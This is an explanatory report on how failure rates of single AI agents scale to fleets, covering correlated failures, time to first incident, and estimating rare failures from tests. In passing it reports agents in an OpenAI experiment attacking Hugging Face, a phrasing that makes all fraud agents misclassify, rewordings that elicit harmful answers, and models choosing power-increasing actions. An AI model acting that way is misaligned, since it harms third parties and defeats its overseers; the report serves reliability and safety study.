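# Reliability of fleets of identical AI agents: from the failure rate of one copy to the failure of the system

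## What a fleet of identical agents is and how reliability is described

An AI agent is a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) together with software that lets it take actions, such as running a program, querying a database or sending a message. A company with one working agent can start more by running the same model again, as long as it has the computing power. Each running copy is an instance, and all the instances of one model that run over the same period make up a fleet, whether or not they exchange messages. A failure that one copy would show once in a century can occur every week among thousands of copies. Because the copies have so much in common, they can also fail at the same moment or pass a failure from one to the next.

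Fleets are already large. An OpenAI experiment that began on July 8, 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated it after some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents ran on several models, so strictly they were several fleets. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which is nearly the same as an instance in this report. They used projected shipments of memory chips to estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable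 models. They estimated only supply and leave open whether there will be enough work for that many agents.

### What the copies share and where they differ

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and store what the model has learnt, so they share a training history and its gaps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "scaffolding" for the software around the weights that carries out actions, feeds the results back to the model, connects it to tools and stores its memory. Operators often give every copy the same scaffolding, system prompt (standing instructions) and credentials.

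Copies may also depend on the same services, even where the operator has tried to keep them apart. OpenAI, for example, intends most of its agents in training and testing to be isolated from one another, but it gave them access to Artifactory, a package manager it hosts internally, so that they could install software packages.

Identical agents differ only in their task, their context (the instructions, documents and earlier results in the model's input) and chance. Chance can lead two copies to produce different text even when they receive exactly the same input. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities. If an operator sets a parameter called temperature to zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical copies should produce identical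 text from the same input.

In practice the text still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers there gave an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

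The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the machine adds them. A server processes requests from many users in batches, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their ranking, and from there each copy continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues give the same explanation in *LLM-42*. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, in a speed test on a smaller model, the reproducible version took 42 seconds to do work that the ordinary one finished in 26.

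An agent works in many steps, each using the result of the one before, so small differences between runs can grow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Average consistency was low for every model, including recent ones.

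*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) traces part of this to random sampling. Across 11 families of frontier models, it finds that failing runs gradually drift from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs tend to share. It also separates the tasks on which a model always succeeds, those on which it always fails, and those that can go either way. In a fleet, a second copy may well succeed where the first failed if the task can go either way, but more copies do not help on a task the model always fails. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random.

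### Errors, failures, incidents and system failures

People often use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, which causes trouble when they describe fleets. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never lead to failures. An agent that misreads a figure in a spreadsheet has an error in its context. If it recalculates two steps later and corrects the figure, nobody outside sees the mistake, but if it delivers the wrong total, it has failed on the task.

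An incident is a failure of at least one instance that has an effect outside its task. For example, an agent asked for a total also deletes the spreadsheet, and the whole office loses it. A system failure occurs when the whole system, rather than one instance, stops working or stops being safe.

A fleet can have an incident without a system failure, or a system failure without an incident. Suppose a shop runs 500 agents to process refunds, and one of them emails a customer's bank details to a stranger. That is an incident, and a serious one for the customer, but the system has not failed, because the other 499 agents still pay refunds. If the payment database's date format changes overnight and every agent halts on every request, the system has failed, because the shop can no longer process refunds. But there has been no incident, because no agent has done anything outside its task.

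A service can also work partially, which Avižienis and colleagues call degraded mode. For example, half the agents might halt and refunds might take three days. They define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. These definitions explain why the two events at the shop feel so different. Leaking bank details hardly affects the reliability of the refund service, whereas all the agents halting destroys it without harming anyone much.

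How bad a failure is and how often it happens are separate quantities, and a single score can hide the one that matters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Series and redundant systems

Whether one copy's failure makes the whole system fail depends on how the copies' work combines. In a series system, every component has to work for the system to work. The shop's 500 agents are a series system with respect to leaks, even though they aren't connected, because a day without a leak requires that none of them leaks anything. Each agent the shop adds is another possible source of a leak.

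In a redundant system, several components must fail before the whole does. The shop might have three agents check every large refund and pay only if at least two approve, so one mistaken approval is not enough to issue a refund. A fleet can be a series system for one kind of failure and redundant for another. The 500 agents are in series for leaks but redundant for getting through the queue, since any of them can take over a request that another has dropped.

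Redundancy helps only insofar as the copies fail on different occasions. If each checker wrongly approves one bad refund in 100 and their mistakes are independent, two checkers will both approve only one in 10,000. If they make their mistakes on the same refunds, both will approve one in 100, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed. Measurements are close to this second case. In the tests in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running the same model both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed.

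### Probability, rate and exposure

Engineers express how often something fails as either a probability per task or a rate per unit of time. The probability is the chance that one instance fails on one task. The rate is the number of failures expected in an hour, a day or a year. Aviation uses a rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Either measure is a per-instance failure rate when it describes a single copy.

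Exposure, the amount of activity during which a failure could have happened, links the two. For agents, the natural unit of exposure is the task. The expected number of failures is the probability of failure per task multiplied by the number of tasks. An agent that does 20 tasks a day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure on each, will average 0.02 failures a day, or one every 50 days.

Such a probability depends on the mix of tasks and conditions, which engineers call the operational profile. This matters for language models, whose abilities Reid and colleagues describe as "spiky". A model may handle expert programming problems but struggle with a basic web page. A different mix of tasks can therefore change the failure rate severalfold, even when the model stays the same.

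Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Assuming independence makes the arithmetic easier, because 10,000 agents working for one day can then be treated as one agent working for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. But the single agent would encounter 27 years of changing websites, software versions and server faults, while every agent in the fleet encounters the same day's conditions. If something about that day makes one copy more likely to fail, it probably does the same to many others.

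Joint failure means that two or more instances fail on the same task or in the same period, whatever the cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) mentions the two main causes: similar agents can react in the same way at the same time to common information, or they can spread errors through a network.

In a common-cause failure, several instances fail from one shared cause. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents approve the transactions. Their agreement then looks like good evidence that nothing is wrong. The phrasing is a shared trigger, a condition that many instances meet at once and that sharply raises the chance of failure in each. *The Illusion of Independent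 Quorums* (2026) deals with shared causes outside the model, such as a corrupted search index, a common source of monitoring data or a tool that all the agents call. Agents that use the same faulty evidence can fail together even if they run on different models.

A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one instance makes others fail. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The other three agents worked competently from the wrong number, which is why Reid and colleagues hold that testing agents one at a time cannot show that the whole system is safe. Checking the messages between agents might have prevented this cascade, but it would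 not have prevented the fraud, where the agents could fail together without communicating.

### An example with 10,000 agents

In an example with invented round numbers, one model runs as 10,000 agents, each doing 20 tasks a day. Each task has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful failure, meaning one whose effects reach beyond the task. Any such failure is an incident.

One of these agents would average 50,000 days, or about 137 years, between harmful failures. Someone who watched it for a whole career would probably conclude that it never fails. But the whole fleet performs 200,000 tasks a day, so it averages one harmful failure every five days.

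That average does not specify the time to first incident, which is how long the fleet operates before any of its 10,000 agents causes one. It also does not specify how many copies fail at once. The operator would see an average of one failure every five days if incidents arrived singly, a few days apart, but also if 1,000 agents failed on a single day and none failed again for more than 13 years. An organisation that could easily cope with the first pattern might not survive the second. Failures may also spread from one copy to others, in which case the one-in-a-million rate covers only the failures that start on their own, and the true total is higher.

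## From one agent's failure rate to the fleet's first incident

The example fleet of 10,000 agents averages one incident every five days, but chance also affects when the first one happens.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the probability that a single task ends in a harmful failure, so the task passes safely with probability 1 − p. If tasks fail independently, the probability that n tasks all pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

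1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation on the right, in which e is about 2.718, is very accurate when p is small. It is also easier to use because it depends only on np, the expected number of failures. A thousand tasks at one in 1,000 and a million tasks at one in a million both give np = 1, and so a 63% chance of at least one failure. The chance is below 100% because one failure is only the average. Some runs of a million tasks contain two or three failures, so others must contain none.

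For the example fleet's 200,000 tasks a day, np is 0.2, which makes the chance of an incident on any given day 18%.

Some tasks are riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability of producing a bad output, so the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When all the probabilities are small, their sum takes the place of np. The paper also notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of 1,000 tasks, which the example fleet completes in about seven minutes, has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

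OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is roughly one alert in tens of thousands of runs, but still six or seven a day. These were alerts rather than incidents, and many came from staff who were deliberately testing the system.

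### How long the fleet waits

To move from tasks to time, let r be one agent's failure rate per day. In the example, an agent does 20 tasks a day and fails one in a million, so r is 0.00002. N agents together fail at the rate Nr, so the expected number of failures over t days is Nrt. The chance that the fleet has had its first incident by day t is therefore 1 − e^(−Nrt). The waiting time for the first incident has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(Nr).

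The mean wait for a first incident is longer than the typical wait because a few fleets go a very long time without one. The median wait is only 69% of the mean, and 63% of fleets have their first incident within the mean wait, while 5% wait more than three times the mean. For the example fleet, the mean is 5 days, the median is 3.5 days, and the chance of an incident reaches 95% by day 15. One such fleet in 20 has its first incident within about six hours of starting.

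| Agents | Mean wait | Median wait | 95% have had an incident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 years | 95 years | 410 years |
| 100 | 500 days | 347 days | 4.1 years |
| 10,000 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 72 minutes | 50 minutes | 3.6 hours |

An operator with one fleet sees only one draw from this distribution. About 6% of fleets like the one in the example get through two weeks without an incident, and their operators might well conclude that the agents are safer than they are. If the rate is constant, the expected wait after those two weeks is still five days, the same as at the start.

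The formula also works for very many independent agents that each fail at fairly regular intervals rather than in this random way, as long as their failures are not synchronized. If each agent contributes only a small part of the total, their combined failures come close to the same random pattern. But if every agent crashes after 1,000 hours because its memory fills up, and the operator started all 10,000 on the same morning, they will all crash on the same day, and 1/(Nr) is useless as a forecast.

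### Agents with different rates

Not every agent in a fleet does the same work, so some fail more often than others. The fleet's failure rate is the sum of the agents' rates. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference*, a set of course notes on reliability, derives this from the rule that independent random streams of events merge into one stream whose rate is their sum. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same rule to different kinds of failure within one component. An agent's rate of leaking data can therefore be added to its rate of deleting files.

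Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 agents keep the one-in-a-million failure probability, while the other 1,000 have access to a payment system and fail 20 times as often. The larger group contributes 0.18 incidents a day and the smaller group 0.4, so the fleet's mean wait drops from 5 days to 1.7. Even if the 9,000 never failed, the mean wait would be only 2.5 days. A tenth of the agents cause over two thirds of the incidents, but an operator who knows only the average failure rate could not tell which agents to fix first.

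### Interruptions in training clusters

Nobody has published a count of incidents for a large fleet of agents along with the number of agents and the hours they ran. The closest measured case is clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Because these are hardware, their failure data can be used to check the arithmetic that links one unit's failure rate to the whole system's, but not to estimate how often agents fail. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed chip can stop the whole job, so the cluster is a series system.

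*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasts five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will probably come in under half an hour. With one link per GPU, five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes.

Failure counts from two GPU clusters are broadly consistent with this kind of division. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one every three hours for the cluster, but less than one per GPU every five years. About 78% of the interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or one every 3.2 days. Scaled up to 16,000 GPUs, that rate predicts a failure about every two and a half hours. The order of magnitude is right, but the close agreement is partly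 luck, because 17 failures is a small sample and the two clusters may not have counted failures in the same way.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested the formula on 11 months of records from two Meta clusters of older A100 chips. On the larger cluster they found 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. One divided by the product of this rate and the number of servers in a job matched the observed time to failure well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. The formula gives 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for one on 131,072, but they could check it only up to about 4,000 GPUs. They also report 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is inconsistent with the roughly 29 hours their own rate implies.

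Extrapolating to much larger systems can also underestimate the failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from Meta, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that rate predicts an interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The paper's figure for that size is one every 18 minutes, described as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The higher rate may be partly because a cluster that large spans several buildings and needs network equipment that a smaller one doesn't. Fleets of agents could have the same problem if growth brings new shared services as well as more copies.

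### A growing fleet

So far N has stayed fixed, but operators add agents. If a fleet starts with N₀ agents and grows continuously at rate g, it has N₀e^(gt) agents at time t. The expected number of incidents by then, which statisticians call the cumulative hazard, is

H(t) = (N₀r/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The chance of at least one incident by time t is 1 − e^(−H(t)), as before but with H(t) in place of Nrt. This chance reaches one half when H(t) is 0.69, so the median wait is (1/g) ln(1 + 0.69g/(N₀r)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

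A small company that runs 10 of the example agents and never adds more has a median wait of 9.5 years for its first incident. If its fleet grew 4.6-fold a year, the median would fall to 1.8 years, by which time it would have about 155 agents. That growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the capacity of the world's hardware to run agents grew in a year, so applying it to one company is only an assumption. Growth hardly matters for a fleet that starts with 10,000 agents, because its first incident usually comes within days.

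Growth also reduces how much a safer model delays the first incident. Cutting the failure rate tenfold lengthens the median wait from 9.5 years to 95 in a fleet of fixed size, but only from 1.8 years to 3.3 in the growing fleet. Each further tenfold cut adds about another year and a half, because the fleet grows tenfold in that time.

In both the fixed and the growing fleet, the median first incident comes after 95 agent-years of combined work, which the growing fleet reaches sooner. The chance of an incident depends on the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, added up over time. This is why *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) insists that a count of failures is not a rate unless the miles, task-hours or tool calls behind it are also recorded. A company that reports three incidents this year and three last year has become much safer if its agents did five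 times as much work this year.

### When the failure rate falls as use grows

Developers fix faults, so r usually changes along with N. In Meta's clusters, r fell as N rose. If the Llama 3 cluster also used eight GPUs per server, it had 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with the 2.3 that Salpekar and colleagues report for the later job. The rate per server fell by about 40%, but the number of servers doubled, so interruptions became slightly more frequent, from one every 3.1 hours to about one every 2.6 hours.

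If each agent's failure rate falls exponentially at rate d while the fleet grows exponentially at rate g, incidents arrive at the rate N₀r₀e^((g−d)t), where N₀ is the starting number of agents and r₀ is the starting failure rate. Incidents become less frequent only if d is larger than g. With use growing 4.6-fold a year, each agent's failure rate must also fall 4.6-fold a year to keep incidents from becoming more frequent.

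Improvement in industry has typically been slower than that. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* reports that when engineers test a product and repair its faults as they go, the failure rate often falls in proportion to t^(−β), where t is operating time and β is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. In its worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, with three of the failures in the first 43 hours. By the end of the test, the estimated time between failures is 310 hours, about twice the average over the whole test. At β = 0.5, total failures grow as the square root of operating time. If a fleet's total operating time grew 4.6-fold a year and its developers improved it at this pace, total incidents would still more than double each year.

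Agents might do better, since one correction to a model or its instructions can reach every copy at once. But hardware operators routinely remove faulty machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to just seven servers, which an operator can take out of service. Shutting down one failed agent achieves much less if the others have the same weights and would fail on the same task.

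### The long run

With a fixed fleet and any fixed failure rate above zero, the expected number of incidents grows without limit over time, so the chance of having had none shrinks towards zero. That chance falls to 1% after 4.6 times the mean wait for the first incident. A safer model only delays the first incident. The same is true if the failure rate falls for a while and then levels off above zero, as NIST's *NHPP power law* assumes it does when improvement work stops.

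A fleet is certain to have an incident eventually unless the expected number of incidents, added up over the whole future, is finite. Suppose a fleet expects 0.1 incidents in its first year and half as many in each year after that. The total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so the chance that it ever has an incident is 18%. If the yearly figures instead fall to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first year's, the sum grows without limit and an incident is certain eventually. The median wait is still more than 500 years, so a claim that an incident is inevitable means little without a date.

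Even a fast decline in the failure rate won't prevent incidents if the fleet is already large. If the failure rate falls tenfold a year while use grows 4.6-fold, the company that starts with 10 agents has a 9% chance of ever having an incident. The operator that starts with 10,000 can expect 94 incidents before the rate becomes negligible, most of them in the first two years.

### Which way the errors run

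The formula 1/(Nr) assumes a constant failure rate, but measured rates vary widely. Kokolis and colleagues measured rates from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At those rates, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail between once every 4.7 hours and once every 40 minutes. A driver bug was the main cause of failures for some months until engineers fixed it, and later a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up. Some of the apparent rises came from new health checks, which detected failures that had probably been happening all along.

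If failures are concentrated early, as NIST finds for most products, a long-run average failure rate makes the first incident look further away than it is. Agents do not wear out as machines do, but their failure rate can still rise when an operator gives them new tasks or wider permissions, which also makes the first incident come sooner than forecast. If the rate instead falls after the forecast is made, the incident comes later.

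Learning from an incident can change the wait for the second and third, but not the wait for the first. If the operator finds the cause and removes it, later incidents will be less frequent than 1/(Nr) predicts. A hurried fix that introduces a new fault will make them more frequent.

Independence is the least plausible assumption for identical copies, but it usually predicts the first incident too early rather than too late. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed np, however the failures depend on one another. On a single day, the example fleet has an 18% chance of an incident if its failures are independent, and at most a 20% chance under any form of dependence. When copies tend to fail together, the chance is lower, because the same number of failures falls on fewer days. If the agents fail 1,000 at a time, about once in 13 years, the formula predicts the first incident far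 too early and greatly underestimates its size. Uncertainty about the failure rate also makes a long period without incidents more likely than the average rate suggests.

Some data on driverless cars show this kind of bunching. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode each month between December 2017 and November 2019, adjusted for mileage. If the events were independent and the rate followed a smooth trend, the ratio of actual to expected variation would be about 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. An improvement in Waymo's rate looked borderline significant when the events were assumed to be independent, but was indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for the extra variation.

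## Estimating failure rates too low to observe in ordinary tests

The operator of a real fleet, unlike the one in the example, has to estimate the failure rate, often from tests with no failures. Such a test is compatible with every failure rate from zero up to some limit.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model completes n independent tasks without a harmful failure. If its failure probability were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made the result less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject, the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

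p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The middle expression is the exact binomial bound for zero failures, and 3/n is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 tasks without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The difference becomes negligible in larger tests.

If a developer runs 300,000 tasks without a harmful failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100,000. The example fleet runs 200,000 tasks a day, so it could still have up to two incidents a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases.

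To support a claim of at most one incident a year, the developer needs an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 73 million tasks, because the fleet does 73 million tasks a year. That takes about 219 million tasks without a failure, or three years of the fleet's work. If one of those tasks fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks, and the developer needs 346 million tasks in total to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault, the model has changed and, strictly, the count starts again.

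To forecast failures rather than just bound their rate, the developer also needs a view of which failure rates were plausible before the test. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m tasks all pass after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300,000 clean tasks, the example fleet would have a 60% chance of a clean first day and an 18% chance of a clean first week. A developer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would be more optimistic, but almost entirely because of those reasons rather than the test.

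All of this assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of failures, n tasks with no detected failures count as only nd tasks, and the bound becomes 3/(nd). If they miss half the failures, twice as many tasks are needed to reach the same bound.

OpenAI's monitoring counts from March 2026, which SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, cover far more runs than most tests. They show no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of runs. If there were 20 million runs, the upper bound is one such alert in 6.7 million runs, and at that rate the example fleet could still have 11 a year. There were also roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, so the random error in their rate is only about 6%, but the uncertainty about the number of runs matters far more. The rate of moderate alerts is one in 20,000 if there were 20 million runs and one in 50,000 if there were 50 million.

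### The classic argument against relying on tests

Engineers of aircraft software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy, an engineer would expect to wait 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a crude estimate.

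Finding and fixing faults until a program is reliable enough can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairs in an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but by then the faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

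Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging slows down in this way. The faults that cause the most failures are usually found first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one command and control system, the test time needed to reach a given mean time to failure was 22 times that mean after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault hardly matters on a single machine, but a fleet of 10,000 continuously running copies would hit it about twice a year.

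A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

They do not think such strict requirements are absurd, because one failure per billion hours still gives a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They object that nobody can demonstrate that a complex program meets the requirement. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but not one low enough for avionics in practice. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably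 not in all.

Agents are easier to test than flight computers in that each agent does relatively few tasks a day and a developer can test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli assumed a program that handles ten inputs a second, and thought that cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies at once. They calculated that a system with only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A million copies of an agent, each doing 20 tasks a day, would finish 219 million tasks in 11 days.

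The test would still use as much computing power as the example fleet uses in three years, on a model that its developer might replace within months. Finding 219 million suitable tasks would also be hard.

### Repeated runs and the wrong mix of tasks

A developer with only 1,000 test tasks could run each one 300 times, for 300,000 runs. How much evidence these runs provide depends on why the model fails. If failures come purely from random sampling and are equally likely on every task, all 300,000 runs count as independent observations. If the model either always fails or always passes a given task, the repeats add no information and the developer has only 1,000 observations. The bound is then three in 1,000, which would allow 600 incidents a day in the example fleet.

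For cases in between, survey statisticians use a formula. If a developer runs m tasks k times each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the runs are worth about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 300,000 runs to the equivalent of about 9,700.

Repeating a task reveals how often the model fails on that task. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no wording designed to get around the models' training. When they took only the most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from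 0.3% to 18%.

But sampling one request 10,000 times reveals little about how a model will respond to a slightly different request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. This often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%, so a developer who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe on that question.

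An agent's success rate can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In the Princeton study of consistency, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions five times. Many models did noticeably worse than with the original instructions, even though most coped well when the experimenters made tools fail or changed data formats. The study's web summary, *Key Findings*, reports a substantial gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

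These measurements concern common failures. One of the two benchmarks has 165 tasks, so running each five times gives 825 runs. Even if a model had passed every run, and the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.36%. Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of agent software per benchmark, and other software might give quite different results.

Grading errors also limit what a benchmark can measure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the other benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. If a grader wrongly marks one run in 1,000 as a failure, a million runs will contain about 1,000 false failures, and finding a real one-in-a-million failure among them will require checking every case.

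The mix of tasks, or operational profile, can bias an estimate even when the grading is perfect. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary task in 10 million, but on one in 1,000 of the tasks that turn out to be impossible. If one task in 1,000 is impossible in real use, the overall rate is

0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000011

or 1.1 in a million. In the example fleet that means an incident every four and a half days. A test set from which the developer has carefully removed all the impossible tasks would predict one every 50 days. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

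A developer who knows the real mix of tasks can test each kind separately and weight the results. This also saves effort, because most of the tests can go to the risky kind, but it doesn't help with tasks that nobody thought to include. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability differs between users, and that engineers had no way to convert a measurement from one environment into a prediction for another. They also report that later operation had sometimes confirmed the predictions when test cases represented real use.

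### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

When a query produces a harmless answer, a pass-or-fail test does not show whether its chance of producing a harmful one was one in 100 or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method measures it for a small set of queries and uses the riskiest of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

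They first estimate the elicitation probability of every query in the test set. They can do this by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Next they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, allows three possible shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, in which the share S of queries that score above ψ approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

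ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a, which is negative, and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have a score near the one that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives this forecast score, −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion turns the score back into a probability.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability of a bad answer by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. The next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. An ordinary test of the first 1,000 queries would probably have produced no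 bad answers.

To forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment, they draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the ordinary ones from the test and the extreme ones from the fitted line. They then combine these probabilities with the product formula for tasks of unequal risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the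 Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

The forecasts were much closer in a second experiment, with an average error of about 15% in the worst probability. Models with different system prompts chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as increasing the model's own power. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the acceptable action may behave differently when it has to act.

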